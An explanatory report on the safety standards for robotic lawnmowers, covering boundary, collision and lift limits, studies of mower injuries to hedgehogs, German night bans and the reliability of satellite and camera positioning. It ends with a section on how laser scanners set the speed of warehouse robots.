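A robotic mower carries spinning blades around a garden, often with nobody watching. Standards committees have set limits for it that are much more precise than the warnings in a robot vacuum's manual. IEC publishes the international standard, IEC 60335-2-107, and CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, publishes a modified version, EN 50636-2-107. These are the closest thing to a written operating envelope for a household robot, although they cover how the mower must behave and leave the choice of garden to the owner.

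### Editions and legal weight

IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2017) is the second edition of the international standard. It covers hazards from the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse of mowers with batteries of up to 75 volts. CENELEC based its 2015 standard on IEC's first edition and later adopted the main changes from the second in an amendment, *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2021). The limits described below come from that amendment.

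Makers can comply with the Machinery Directive, the EU's safety law for machines, without following the standard, but if they follow it, authorities presume that the mower meets the requirements the standard covers. *Safety of household and similar appliances*, an entry in the Czech database Information system Product regulation, gives October 11, 2023 as the last date on which makers could rely on the standard without its 2021 amendment.

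Both texts are still changing. IEC amended its version again in November 2021. CENELEC's *Sicherheit elektrischer Geräte für den Hausgebrauch und ähnliche Zwecke* (2026), a draft fourth amendment, would adopt IEC's new clause on obstruction sensors, which register a collision. CENELEC planned to publish the amendment in July 2026, but EVS's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2015), a page from the Estonian standards body, still listed it as a draft in August. IEC's *Electric motor-operated hand-held tools, transportable tools and lawn and garden machinery* (2026), a draft successor to IEC's current version, would move mowers out of the household appliance series and raise the battery limit to 250 volts.

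### The edge of the lawn

In automatic mode, a mower must not be able to leave its working area. The boundary can be a wire that emits a signal or an area programmed in advance, as with the satellite boundaries of newer mowers. CENELEC allows the mower to overshoot the boundary by at most one machine length. A mower 60 cm long could therefore have its whole body over the line and still comply. This can be dangerous near a pond or a sidewalk, so an installer should keep the boundary at least one machine length away from such places.

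If the mower loses the signal it uses to recognize the working area, its blades must stop within 5 seconds, and it must either travel no more than 1 m or end up no more than 1 m from where it lost the signal. The second option presumably lets the mower turn on the spot to search for the signal. If it finds the signal again, it may resume mowing after the start-up warning that precedes cutting.

CENELEC also covers mowers that someone has carried elsewhere. A mower must not operate more than 1 m outside the boundary of its working area unless a person is steering it. No such rule stops a robot vacuum from running after someone puts it down on the wrong floor.

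Test laboratories also check these limits with electronic faults, introduced one at a time. A mower with a fault is allowed up to 2 m and 10 seconds, twice the normal limits. A person must then restart the blades by hand, and the mower may allow only one attempt.

These clauses come close to what Hawkins and ISO ask of automated vehicles, since they set a testable boundary and require a safe response when the mower can no longer locate it. However, the only condition they define this way is the mower's position. The working area does not depend on the time of day or on whether a child or an animal is on the grass.

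### Collisions

The main limits in the 2021 amendment are:

| Event | Limit |
|---|---|
| Mower crosses the boundary | At most one machine length |
| Mower loses the boundary signal | At most 1 m of travel or displacement; blades stop within 5 s |
| Lift or tilt sensor activates | Blades stop within 2 s |
| Mower hits an obstacle | At most 5 J of kinetic energy |
| Mower pushes against an obstacle | At most 260 N for the first 0.5 s, then at most 130 N |
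| Obstruction sensor stays active for 3 s | Blades stop |

Every mower must have at least one obstruction sensor. When it activates, the drive in the direction of travel must stop within a time that depends on the mower's shape and speed:

t = D/v

Here D is the distance from the mower's front edge to the nearest point that the blade tips reach, and v is the mower's speed as it approaches the obstacle. If D is 0.15 m and v is 0.5 m/s, the drive must stop within 0.3 seconds. Even without slowing down, the mower would travel only 15 cm in that time, which would bring the blades just up to the point where the front edge touched the obstacle. At 1 m/s, the limit would be 0.15 seconds. A maker can meet the rule with quicker braking, a lower speed or a wider gap between the front edge and the blades.

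When an obstacle activates the mower's sensor, the mower has 3 seconds to move off in another direction so that the sensor is no longer active. The blades have to stop only if it fails to do so. The rule therefore protects an obstacle that stays where it is and is firm enough to activate the sensor and start the time limit.

Typical mowers have less energy at top speed than the limit allows. A 12 kg mower would reach the 5-joule limit at about 0.9 m/s. *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2021) reports that Husqvarna, a Swedish maker, gave the top speeds of its mowers as 21 to 39 m per minute, or 0.35 to 0.65 m/s. At 0.65 m/s, a 12 kg mower would have about 2.5 joules of kinetic energy, half the limit.

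Forces of 260 N and 130 N are about the weights of 26 kg and 13 kg objects. CENELEC takes suitable values from ISO/TS 15066, a guide to the safety of robots that work alongside people. The force limits are therefore based on what a human body can tolerate.

The mower must also have a prominent stop button on top, at least 35 mm across, that works with a push of no more than 30 N and overrides every other control. To restart the mower, someone must either perform two separate actions, enter a code of at least four characters, or respond to a series of prompts. A button like this might have helped the woman in Changwon, who couldn't find a way to switch off her robot vacuum.

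### Lifting and tilting

A lift sensor detects when the mower is lifted off the ground, and a tilt sensor detects when it leans too far. When either activates, the blades must stop within 2 seconds. If the mower then tries to free itself, it must move away in a different direction with its blades stopped.

The UK committee voted against the standard because it thought the lift sensor's 60° operating angle was excessive, according to the foreword to the British edition, BSI's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2015). BSI had to publish the standard anyway because it is a member of CENELEC. The foreword doesn't explain the objection further. If the angle is the one between the mower and the ground, the front of a 60 cm mower would be about half a meter off the ground before the standard required the sensor to react. A child could easily reach under it at that height.

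The 2021 amendment also contains an incorrect formula. If a fault keeps the blades turning for too long, one permitted outcome is that they have at most 0.1 joules of rotational energy left after twice the normal stopping time. CENELEC prints this energy as E = ½Iω, where I is the blades' moment of inertia (their resistance to changes in rotation) and ω is their angular velocity. The correct formula is E = ½Iω².

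Suppose a blade disc has a moment of inertia of 0.001 kg·m². With the correct formula, ½Iω², it reaches the 0.1-joule limit at about 14 radians per second, or 135 revolutions per minute. The printed formula, ½Iω, gives 200 radians per second, or about 1,900 revolutions per minute, at which the disc would really have 20 joules, 200 times the limit. An engineer would probably notice the error, since ½Iω doesn't give a result in joules.

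### Artificial feet and a plain cylinder

To check whether a person could touch the blades, test laboratories push foot probes under the edge of the mower from all sides. They hold the base of each probe level at any height and then tilt it up to 15° forward or backward. They stop pushing when the horizontal force reaches 20 N, the mower's housing lifts or moves, or the probe reaches the path of the blades.

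IEC introduced a test for a standing child's foot in the 2017 edition of the standard. The list of figures in the consolidated edition, IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2021), also includes a probe for a kneeling child and the positions for applying it. A kneeling or crawling child's foot lies flat on the grass, so it can reach under a mower in ways a standing child's foot can't.

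The German consumer group Stiftung Warentest tested mowers in 2022 and 2024 and found that some reacted too late, or not at all, to a dummy of a crawling child's foot. Others failed to stop when testers pushed a beech rod several centimeters thick underneath. These results appear in Stadt München's *Umsetzung eines nächtlichen Fahrverbots für Mähroboter zum Schutz von Igeln* (2025), a paper by Munich's environment department on a possible night ban on mowers.

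CENELEC specifies a different test object for mowers that use a non-contact sensor to slow down before a collision so that they stay within the force limits. The sensor must respond to a rigid, non-metallic cylinder, 70 mm in diameter and 400 mm high, standing on end. The cylinder must match the background in color and the surroundings in temperature.

Because of these details, a sensor can't pass by relying on metal, color contrast or body heat. The cylinder is about as thick as a child's lower leg and roughly as high as an adult's knee, so it probably stands in for a leg. A sensor pointed straight ahead 20 cm above the ground could easily detect it, but would miss anything 10 cm tall.

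### A low animal that stays where it is

Hedgehogs are about that height. They are active mainly at night and often look for food on lawns. Rasmussen and colleagues suggest making dummies 7 cm high to represent young, independent hedgehogs that weigh less than 400 g, and at least 10 cm high to represent adults that weigh more than 600 g.

None of the standard's test objects resembles such an animal. A child's foot is attached to a leg, which the mower's housing would hit, but a hedgehog has nothing above it. A 600 g hedgehog also weighs only about 6 N, so a push of roughly that strength would probably slide it or tip it over. A mower whose sensor responds only to a push of at least 30 N could comply with the force limits and still shove the hedgehog along without detecting it, much as the robot vacuum in Tokyo pushed the electric heater.

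The mower may then drive over the animal, which would lift the mower's front and activate the lift sensor, but the blades may not stop in time. If the blades are 15 cm behind the front edge and the mower moves at 0.38 m/s, they reach the animal 0.4 seconds after first contact, while the standard allows them 2 seconds to stop.

The standard excludes wildlife from its scope as well as its tests. IEC states that the standard does not consider environmental aspects other than noise. The draft successor covers hazards "encountered by all persons", so harm to animals seems to remain outside its scope. This is understandable, since product safety standards exist mainly to protect people, but a buyer who sees that a mower meets the standard could easily assume that it is safe for animals too.

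Hedgehogs can reach 50 m per minute, which is faster than any of Husqvarna's mowers, but they usually did not run from an approaching mower in a 2023 experiment. In *Facing Danger*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) let a Husqvarna mower without blades approach 50 live hedgehogs at 0.38 m/s, twice each. The hedgehogs came from a Danish rehabilitation center and were ready for release. In 43 of the 100 encounters, the hedgehog stood upright with its snout tucked in, and in 41 it stood with its snout exposed. It ran away in 15 encounters and curled up in one.

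The researchers had placed the hedgehogs upright with their snouts tucked in, which may have made that posture more common. They also stopped the mower 0.5 m away, or 1 m away in the first ten animals' tests, so some hedgehogs might still have run at the last moment if it had kept going. At the mower's speed, they would have had about 1.3 seconds to escape from half a meter away. The hedgehogs reacted more timidly in the second encounter, which suggests that they may learn to be careful, but only if they survive the first one unhurt.

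### Collision tests with dead hedgehogs

In August and September 2020, Rasmussen and colleagues tested 18 mower models on hedgehogs that had died in rehabilitation centers. They drove each mower at hedgehogs from four weight classes, placed in three positions, for a total of 216 runs. No mower, including those with ultrasonic sensors or a camera, detected a hedgehog without touching it. None detected a juvenile under 200 g at all, although many were so small that the blades passed over them.

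The researchers left out the 36 runs in which a juvenile passed under the mower with no visible injury. In 45 of the other 180 runs, the blades caused injuries ranging from small punctures to a partial decapitation. In other runs, the mower drove onto the hedgehog but the blades stopped in time or didn't break the skin, so the safety functions that CENELEC requires helped some of the animals.

Injury rates varied greatly between models. Gardena's Sileno Life caused no injuries in ten counted runs, while Honda's Miimo HRM 3000 injured the animal in eight of nine and Honda's HRM 40 Live in none of twelve. Mowers with fixed blades injured the animal in 54% of runs, compared with 14% for mowers with pivoting blades, which fold away when they hit something harder than grass. Mowers with a skid plate, which shields the blades from below, caused one injury in 38 runs.

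These comparisons are less certain than they look. The statistical tests treated all runs as independent, but each mower accounted for up to 12 of them, so the comparison is effectively between 18 machines. Some features also tend to occur together. For example, all the mowers with front-wheel drive had pivoting blades, so the blades may explain their lower injury rate.

*Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs (Erinaceus europaeus)* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2023) reports a second round of tests, carried out in 2023 on 19 models, using hedgehogs of 250 to 600 g in six positions based on how the live animals had behaved. The researchers found no clear effect of any technical feature once they allowed for differences between models and the height of the hedgehog. This doesn't refute the earlier result for pivoting blades, because 17 of the 19 mowers had them,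 leaving few mowers without them for comparison.

Of the three measures of size, height best predicted injury to hedgehogs. The risk rose with height up to about 7 cm and then fell. A likely reason is that shorter hedgehogs fit under the blades, while taller ones push against the housing and activate the sensor.

A mower turned away before touching the hedgehog in only one run. When the researchers repeated that run, the mower drove onto the animal. They suspect it had detected something larger in the background the first time, such as the camera filming the test. None of the mowers in this round had its own camera, so the results can't show how well newer models with cameras avoid hedgehogs.

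All these tests measure what happens after a mower meets a hedgehog. They don't measure how often that happens, and Rasmussen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate the likelihood of an encounter. In 2024 Anne Berger, one of the researchers in the second round, published a collection of cases of cut injuries in German hedgehogs. Case collections can document the harm, but they don't give a rate. Hedgehogs tend to hide when they are hurt, so people probably never find many of the injured ones.

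### A proposed hedgehog test

Rasmussen and colleagues want to add hedgehog dummies to the standard's test objects. They propose driving each mower at two dummies, one for each of the sizes above, on the same kind of coconut mat that CENELEC already recommends for safety tests. The mower would approach each dummy 20 times in each of three positions, for 120 runs in total. It could carry a "safe for hedgehogs" label only if it never did more than nudge or flip a dummy. Driving onto a dummy even once would rule out the label even if it caused no injury, and a single injury would make the mower fail the test.

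The test could reliably exclude bad mowers, but it has too few runs for the label to mean that a mower is harmless. A mower that injured one small hedgehog in 100 would still have about a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of completing 60 runs with the small dummy without an injury. For a mower that injured one in 20, the chance would be only about 5%.

The researchers warn that an unrealistic hedgehog dummy could lead makers to change their designs in ways that harm real hedgehogs. Their evidence that a firmer body gives the same results is limited to 12 runs with frozen animals. The proposed test would also leave out frogs, young birds and juvenile hedgehogs under 200 g, although no mower in the 2020 tests detected a juvenile that small.

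### Night bans

Until mowers can avoid hedgehogs, the simplest protection is to keep the two apart. Rasmussen and colleagues advise owners to mow only in daylight and to check the lawn for animals first. Mowing only in daylight adds a time-of-day limit to the operating envelope that the standard doesn't include.

Some German cities have made the advice compulsory. Cologne was the first large city to do so, on October 1, 2024, according to Stadt München. Others followed, including Bayreuth and Freiburg. Stadt Bayreuth's *Allgemeinverfügung* (2025) and Stadt Freiburg's *Allgemeinverfügung* (2026) are general orders that apply to anyone who runs a robotic mower in the city. Both require mowers to stay off from half an hour before sunset until half an hour after sunrise. Stadt Dortmund's *Allgemeinverfügung* also includes amphibians, reptiles and invertebrates among the animals that its night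 ban protects.

In favour of a night-time ban, Stadt Münster argues that it restricts mowers without preventing sensible use, since they can still work all day. Hedgehogs also face other pressures. Stadt Cottbus' *Allgemeinverfügung zum Verbot des nächtlichen Betriebes von Mährobotern im Stadtgebiet Cottbus/Chóśebuz* (2026) cites the loss of insects and hedges in the countryside, which has made gardens and parks an important refuge. An opponent of the bans could use the same facts to argue that mowers are a minor part of the problem. Neither side can settle how large that part is without a count of encounters between mowers and hedgehogs.

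Munich's environment department advised against a ban in May 2025, even though nearly all the groups on the city council had called for one. It accepted that mowers can seriously injure hedgehogs and that German law forbids killing specially protected animals even by accident, but it doubted that the city had enough legal grounds for a general order. It preferred to persuade owners to stop mowing at night and ask the mayor to press for a national rule.

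Munich already has a partial ban, because its noise rules forbid private owners to run mowers from 8 p.m. to 8 a.m. The department admits that it can hardly check whether owners comply. The hours also don't change with the time of sunset. In mid-October the sun sets at about 6:30 p.m., so on a weekday a quiet mower may legally run for an hour and a half after sunset, when hedgehogs are already active.

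The rules for commercial mowing have another gap. Germany's federal noise regulation restricts the hours for lawnmowers, but the definition Bavaria uses covers only machines that a person guides or drives, so it excludes robotic mowers. The department thinks this hardly matters in practice because it doubts that businesses use robotic mowers at night.

Rasmussen and colleagues asked manufacturers to supply mowers for the 2023 tests, but only Husqvarna and the German company STIHL did. Most of the tests took place at Husqvarna's headquarters, which gave the researchers a good test hall but meant that a company they were testing was also their host. They found that the newly tested models were generally less harmful to hedgehogs than the earlier ones. The Munich councilors who called for a ban, however, argued that makers' technical efforts had not reversed the decline in hedgehogs.

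Makers could also enforce the time limit. A mower that has the date and its location can calculate when the sun sets, so it could return to its charging station half an hour before sunset without any action by the owner or a city inspector. An owner could presumably override this setting, but most people would have no reason to.

A blanket ban gives makers little reason to build a mower that avoids hedgehogs, because even a perfect one would have to stay off at night. To address this, a council motion in Stadt Karlsruhe (2025) proposes that the city consider a night ban that exempts mowers shown not to harm vertebrates, though it notes that no standard for such mowers exists yet. The proposed hedgehog test could fill part of that gap, but it would not justify a full exemption, because a mower that passed it might still run over a toad.

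## From boundary wire to satellite and camera boundaries in mowers

CENELEC's limits at the edge of the lawn depend on the mower detecting that edge correctly. Early robotic mowers detected it with a boundary wire. Many newer ones compute their position and compare it with a stored map, so the owner doesn't have to lay a wire, but the boundary can fail in different ways.

### How a boundary wire works

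The owner lays a wire around the lawn and connects both ends to the charging station, which sends a pulsing current through the loop. The current produces a magnetic field that circles the wire, so it points up on one side and down on the other. ABC7 Chicago's *LawnBott lawn mowers recalled due to laceration hazard*, a reprinted recall notice for an early model, describes the mowers as "detecting the signal of a perimeter cable".

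The changing field induces a voltage in a detector coil inside the mower. When the coil crosses the wire, the field through it reverses, which inverts the voltage pattern. Because the pulses are asymmetric, the mower can tell the inverted pattern from the normal one, and it turns back when it detects the inversion.

The field is weak. At a distance r from a long straight wire carrying a current I, its strength is

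B = μ₀I/(2πr)

where μ₀ is a physical constant, 4π × 10⁻⁷ in standard units. A current of 1 A would give 0.2 microtesla at 1 m, less than 1% of the Earth's field. The coil can still pick it up, because the Earth's field is steady and a coil responds to changes.

A mower with a boundary wire only has to detect which side of the wire it is on, not where it is. If a spade cuts the wire, the current stops in the whole loop and the coil detects nothing. The standard's rule for a lost signal then requires the blades to stop. Consumer NZ, a New Zealand consumer group, lists this disruption as a drawback of wires, along with having to move the wire whenever the mowing area changes. The disruption is also a safeguard, since an owner who finds the mower stopped in long grass will look for the break.

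### The move away from wires

Volta, then an Italian company, launched a camera-guided mower that needed no boundary wire in 2019, and Husqvarna announced a satellite-guided one in 2020. These early satellite mowers needed a reference station in the garden. Correction data sent over the internet can now replace that station, according to *Autonomous robotic lawn mowers*, a page from the satellite receiver maker u-blox.

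None of the nine mowers in Consumer Reports' *3 Best Robotic Lawn Mowers of 2026, Expert-Tested and Reviewed* needed a wire, though nine models may not represent the whole market. Consumer NZ still recommends wires for smaller properties, fixed mowing areas and places with poor satellite reception. In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission banned sales of foreign-made "advanced robotic devices", including mowers, except for models it had already approved. The ban is unrelated to boundaries but could affect which mowers are available in the United States.

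### How RTK positioning works

Ordinary GPS is accurate only to within 4.9 m in good conditions, so a litter-collecting robot that relied on it might drive through a fence, according to *AI for Green Spaces* (2026). A receiver works out its distance from each satellite by timing a coded signal. Each element of the basic GPS code is about 293 m long, so a receiver that aligns the code to within 1% of an element still has an error of about 3 m.

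Real-time kinematic (RTK) positioning measures the radio wave that carries the code. On the main GPS frequency, one wave is only 19 cm long, and 1% of that is about 2 mm. The difficulty is that every wave looks the same. The distance to a satellite, leaving aside clock and atmospheric errors, is

distance = (N + φ) × 19 cm

where φ is the fraction of a wave, which the receiver can measure, and N is the number of whole waves, which it has to work out. If N is wrong by one, the distance is wrong by 19 cm.

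The reference station is a second receiver at a known, fixed position. It observes the same satellites through almost the same atmosphere, so the two receivers share most of their errors. The station sends its observations to the mower, which combines them with its own so that the shared errors cancel. The mower's receiver can then estimate the whole-wave counts.

At first these estimates are decimals, and the result is called a float solution. *Wire-free Robot Mower RTK Accuracy Guide for Precise Boundary Mapping in 2026*, from RTKdata, which sells correction data, puts the error of a float solution at a few centimeters to about a meter. Once the receiver has settled on whole numbers that fit the observations, it has a fixed solution, accurate to about 1–2 cm horizontally in open sky close to the station. The error grows by roughly 1 cm for every 10 km from the station.

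### Blocked sky and reflected signals

RTKdata advises a clear view of the sky from about 15° above the horizon, which is difficult for a machine so close to the ground. If the antenna is 0.3 m high, a 1.8 m fence blocks part of this view whenever the mower is within about 5.6 m of it (1.5 m ÷ tan 15°). In a garden less than 11 m wide with a fence on each side, the mower never has the recommended view. Receivers that use several satellite systems can often work with the part of the sky that remains visible.

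Trees cause similar trouble. *Validation of Real-Time Kinematic (RTK) Devices on Sheep* reports errors below 0.1 m with a clear view of the sky and around 1 m when researchers walked the livestock trackers into an area with trees. *ForVis* (2026) describes drone flights with a newer receiver whose specified horizontal accuracy is about 6 mm. It held a fixed solution only intermittently under forest canopy, although the researchers couldn't rule out the mobile data link as a cause.

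u-blox advertises a fixed solution more than 95% of the time in real-world tests. If the remaining 5% applied to an hour of mowing, it would amount to three minutes. Those minutes would probably not be spread evenly over the lawn, because walls, hedges and trees tend to stand along its edge, where accuracy matters most.

Reflections are harder to detect than gaps. A signal that bounces off a wall or a metal shed arrives late, which makes the satellite seem farther away. *Optimization-Based Outlier Accommodation for Tightly Coupled RTK-Aided Inertial Navigation Systems* (2024) puts the direct effect on the carrier wave at less than a quarter of a wavelength, or about 5 cm. The same reflections can shift the code measurement by tens of meters in dense cities. *Robust Position Estimation by Rao-Blackwellized Particle Filter without Integer Ambiguity Resolution* (2025) explains that signals arriving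 only by reflection can also lead the receiver to settle on the wrong whole numbers, producing a fixed solution that is wrong.

*Deep urban unaided precise Global Navigation Satellite System vehicle positioning* (2019) reports a road test of nearly two hours in Austin, Texas, including the dense city center. The system had a correct fix 85% of the time and an incorrect one 2.4% of the time, so about one fix in 36 was wrong. A garden has fewer tall buildings, but a consumer mower may have a cheaper antenna, so the figure doesn't apply directly to mowers.

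### Outside the lawn but inside the map

Suppose a mower 0.7 m long is 1 m closer to the road than its software computes. The software turns it around when the computed front edge reaches the boundary, but by then the real front edge is 1 m past the boundary and the rear edge is 0.3 m past it. The whole mower is on the sidewalk with its blades turning, while the app shows it on the grass.

This is 0.3 m more than the one machine length of overshoot that CENELEC allows. The rule for lost signals doesn't apply because the satellite signals and corrections are still arriving. If they had all stopped, the mower would have had to stop its blades within 5 seconds and stay within 1 m. A partial failure can therefore be worse than a complete one, since the mower may continue along the sidewalk for as long as the error lasts. An alert that the mower has left its area would not help if it relies on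 the same computed position.

Makers can reduce this risk when the receiver detects that its position solution is poor. The receiver flags a float solution as less accurate, and the software can then slow or stop the mower. RTKdata says the response varies by model, and some mowers keep going. A research robot in *Relatively Lazy* (2021), which navigated by camera and satellite, behaved more safely. When darkness fell while it had no satellite signal, its estimated uncertainty passed a threshold and it stopped.

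A wrong fix can defeat that safeguard, because the receiver treats the position as accurate. Software can test the fix against later measurements, but *Low-Cost Inertial Aiding for Deep-Urban Tightly-Coupled Multi-Antenna Precise GNSS* (2022) points out that a longer checking period delays detection. At 0.5 m/s, the mower travels another half meter for each second of delay.

The owner's main protection is a margin between the boundary and any hazard. To allow for a 1 m error as well as the permitted overshoot, the boundary for a 0.7 m mower must be 1.7 m from a pond or road. Even a 1 m margin all round would leave 36% of a 10 by 10 m lawn uncut, so most owners will want a wide margin only beside hazards. RTKdata's guide suggests starting with a wide margin and narrowing it after weeks of stable mowing. That is poor advice near a road, because the guide also lists new foliage and a newly parked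 car among the reasons a mower that worked yesterday may fail today.

### Maps that are wrong from the start

A mower can also record its virtual boundary in the wrong place during setup. In *I used a robot lawnmower for a month*, from the British consumer magazine *Which?*, the tester installed a reference station and then drove the mower around the lawn to record the boundary. If the receiver has only a float solution during that lap, the map will include the position error. Later, with a good fix, the mower will follow the wrong line to within a couple of centimeters. An owner can also misplace a boundary wire, but can see where it is while laying it.

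The map can also shift after a correct start. The mower computes its position relative to the reference station, whose coordinates it takes as fixed. If someone knocks the station 30 cm toward the road, every boundary moves the same distance in that direction. The receiver can still obtain a perfect fix, so its quality measure does not reveal the shift.

### What cameras, lidar and inertial sensors add

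Some camera software tracks visual landmarks to build a map and locate the mower on it, a technique called visual SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping). Other software looks for the lawn's edge directly.

Schmidt, Daubermann and colleagues (2024), in *ROVER*, tested visual SLAM on a modified mower prototype in two gardens, a park and two campus lawns. Three of the researchers worked for STIHL, the mower maker. They drove the machine by hand three times around the edge of each lawn, while a surveying instrument tracked it to within millimeters. They then ran seven existing programs on the recordings, without satellite positioning. The average position errors depended heavily on the light:

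| | Day | Dusk | Night | Night with lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven programs | 2.59 m | 3.69 m | 7.44 m | 4.28 m |
| DROID-SLAM, depth camera | 0.32 m | 1.28 m | 5.62 m | 0.51 m |
| OpenVINS, stereo camera and inertial sensor | 2.26 m | 1.25 m | 1.53 m | 2.53 m |

Two programs that used a single camera did badly in all conditions and made the average worse. Even so, only two of the seven programs had a daytime error below 1 m. The lamp removed most of DROID-SLAM's night-time error, although Schmidt and colleagues call its benefit marginal. DROID-SLAM's error was 0.34 m in winter but 3.87 m in summer, when vegetation was dense and most people need to mow. The programs also ran on a powerful desktop computer, which a mower doesn't have.

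Like a boundary wire, software that detects the lawn's edge works without tracking the mower's position. *Edge Coverage Path Planning for Robot Mowing* (2022) lists several methods, including one that classifies image textures and another that shines a line of infrared light on the grass. But the lawn has to end at something that looks different, so a camera can't find the edge where two neighbors' lawns meet without a fence. Fallen leaves or dry, brown grass could also cause errors in a program that relies on color. *Obstacle Detection System for Agricultural Mobile Robot Application Using RGB-D Cameras* describes one such program, by Franzius and colleagues, which adapts its color settings to changing light but assumes that the ground ahead is flat.

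Lidar works in the dark and can locate a mower by matching walls, trunks and fences to a stored map, but it needs surroundings with distinct shapes. In *Kilometer-scale autonomous navigation in subarctic forests* (2021), a robot's lidar-based position estimate sometimes jumped on trails where dense trees looked alike on both sides, which eventually made the system fail. A long, uniform hedge might cause the same problem, and a wide lawn may have too few objects within the sensor's range.

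An inertial sensor measures acceleration and rotation, so it needs neither light nor landmarks, but its errors grow with time. A constant acceleration error a produces a position error of ½at². With an assumed acceleration error of 0.01 m/s², the position error is 0.6 m after 11 seconds and 18 m after a minute. *Standalone and RTK GNSS on 30,000 km of North American Highways* (2019) reported a median interruption to fixed solutions of 11 seconds, with some interruptions lasting more than a minute. Counting wheel turns slows the drift, except when the wheels slip on wet grass.

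Combining these sensors fills gaps and also lets the mower check one against another. If the satellite position places the mower on the lawn but the camera detects pavement, the mower has reason to stop, even if the receiver has a fix. This check could catch the 1 m error in the example above if the maker programs the mower to give the camera priority there. It wouldn't help on a neighbor's grass or, with most cameras, at night. RTKdata recommends combined systems but concedes that a wire may still suit lawns with dense canopy and safety-critical edges, although the company sells the alternative.

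### Tests, recalls and an escaped mower

Independent tests provide little information about how often mowers leave their areas. Consumer Reports checks whether a mower stops when a person comes close, whether its blades stop when someone lifts it, and whether it would run over a foot. Its test lawn has flower beds, a patio and a tree, so the testers would probably notice a mower that strayed. But the safety tests it lists don't include staying inside the boundary, so "top marks for safety" may not cover it.

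Recalls have dealt with other defects. CPSC (2008), the US product safety agency, announced the LawnBott recall because a foot could reach the blades from the side and the blades kept turning when someone lifted the mower. CPSC's *Husqvarna Recalls All-Wheel Drive Robotic Lawnmowers Due to Fire Hazard* (2022) concerns overheating batteries, and CPSC's *STIHL Incorporated Recalls Docking Stations Sold with STIHL iMOW Robotic Lawn Mowers* (2023) concerns a short-circuit risk. A British notice on Honda's Miimo mowers, republished by Bromley Council, warns that the obstacle sensor can stick. Recalls are better suited to faulty parts than to position errors that occur only in one owner's garden, such as beside a metal shed, so this record is weak evidence that mowers stay where they should.

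Mowers sometimes leave the property. A driver found one traveling along a road near Plouaret in Brittany, probably in 2025, and took it back to its owner. According to *Runaway Robot Lawnmower Found on Brittany Road, Safely Returned by Motorist*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, nobody was hurt. The driver and the local press blamed a mapping and GPS error, but no technical investigation has confirmed this. The property's gate was open, and closing it would probably have kept the mower off the road whatever the cause.

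## How laser scanners set the speed of warehouse robots

A robotic mower is allowed to bump into an obstacle because CENELEC limits the collision to 5 joules. Warehouse robots move with far more energy. The MiR250, a transport robot from the Danish company Mobile Industrial Robots, carries up to 250 kg at up to 2 m/s (MiR, 2024). At that speed, a full load alone has 500 joules of kinetic energy, so the robot has to stop before it reaches a person. It monitors the floor ahead with safety laser scanners, and the distance they cover limits how fast it can safely drive.

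### From contact strips to light pulses

Automated guided vehicles, the forerunners of AMRs, used to carry a contact sensor called a bump strip. The vehicle braked only after the strip touched something, so it had to drive slowly enough to stop without hurting anyone. If the strip could compress by 10 cm and the brakes slowed the vehicle by 1 m/s every second, the vehicle could go no faster than about 0.45 m/s and still stop before its rigid body hit a leg, even if it braked at the instant of contact.

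SICK, a German sensor maker, released an early area scanner in 1976 and one with a higher safety rating in 1994. SICK's *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* (2021) says vehicles can drive much faster because scanners detect people without touching them.

A scanner sends out a pulse of infrared light and times its return. Light from an object 3 m away comes back after 20 billionths of a second. A rotating mirror sweeps the pulses through a flat plane, which is horizontal on a vehicle. SICK's *Operating Instructions microScan3 Pro I/O* (2023) describes a scanner that covers 275° every 30 to 50 milliseconds. In one setting, its measurements are 0.39° apart, which leaves gaps of about 27 mm at 4 m, too narrow for a leg to fit in.

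An engineer draws a protective field within this plane. If the scanner detects an object in the field, it switches off its safety outputs and the vehicle makes a protective stop. Heavy dirt on the scanner's cover also triggers a stop. The scanner should detect dark trousers, because it can detect surfaces that reflect only 1.8% of the light. SICK puts the probability of a dangerous failure at 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or about one in 12.5 million hours. A person is therefore more likely to get hurt somewhere the scanner does not cover, or because it was set up badly, than because it failed.

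### How long the protective field must be

SICK calculates the length of the field as

S_L = S_A + TZ + Z_R + Z_F + Z_B

S_A is the stopping distance, and the other terms are safety supplements. For a vehicle with speed v, total response time t and constant deceleration a, the stopping distance is

S_A = vt + v²/(2a)

The vehicle's stopping distance is the distance it covers before it starts to brake plus the braking distance, which quadruples when the speed doubles.

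TZ covers measurement error and is 65 mm for the shorter-range versions of this scanner and 100 mm for the longest. Z_R adds 350 mm if the field is within 6 m of a retroreflector, a material that sends light straight back to its source. Z_F allows for feet, because the scanner usually detects the leg above them. It is 150 mm for a vehicle with less than 120 mm of ground clearance, although SICK accepts a smaller value in some cases. Z_B allows for brakes that weaken with age, and the vehicle's maker provides its value.

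With a response time of 0.3 s, a deceleration of 1 m/s², no reflectors nearby and no allowance for worn brakes, the results are:

| Speed | Travel before braking | Braking distance | Stopping distance | Field length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.09 m | 0.05 m | 0.14 m | 0.35 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.50 m | 0.80 m | 1.02 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.45 m | 1.13 m | 1.58 m | 1.79 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.60 m | 2.00 m | 2.60 m | 2.82 m |

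A vehicle at 1.5 m/s is five times as fast as one at 0.3 m/s but needs almost twelve times the stopping distance. For the same reason, a longer scanner range raises the allowed speed less than proportionally. Under these assumptions, a 4 m field allows about 2.5 m/s and a 9 m field about 3.9 m/s, so more than twice the range gives only about 1.6 times the speed.

Warehouses rarely have that much clear floor. A shelf in the field stops the vehicle just as a person does, so a vehicle 1 m from a shelf can't approach it at more than about 1 m/s. Stops also lose time, because a fully loaded MiR250 needs 9.5 m to reach top speed again. Operators therefore want the field to be as short as the calculation allows.

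Some of them make the field shorter than that. The occupational safety institute of the German accident insurers (DGUV) studied scanners on transport vehicles. *Using laser scanners* (2015) reports that users often ignored the manufacturers' supplements or poorly understood how scanners work. Leaving out the supplements matters most at low speed. At 0.3 m/s they make up about 60% of the field, so without them the vehicle might stop with its front edge on someone's toes.

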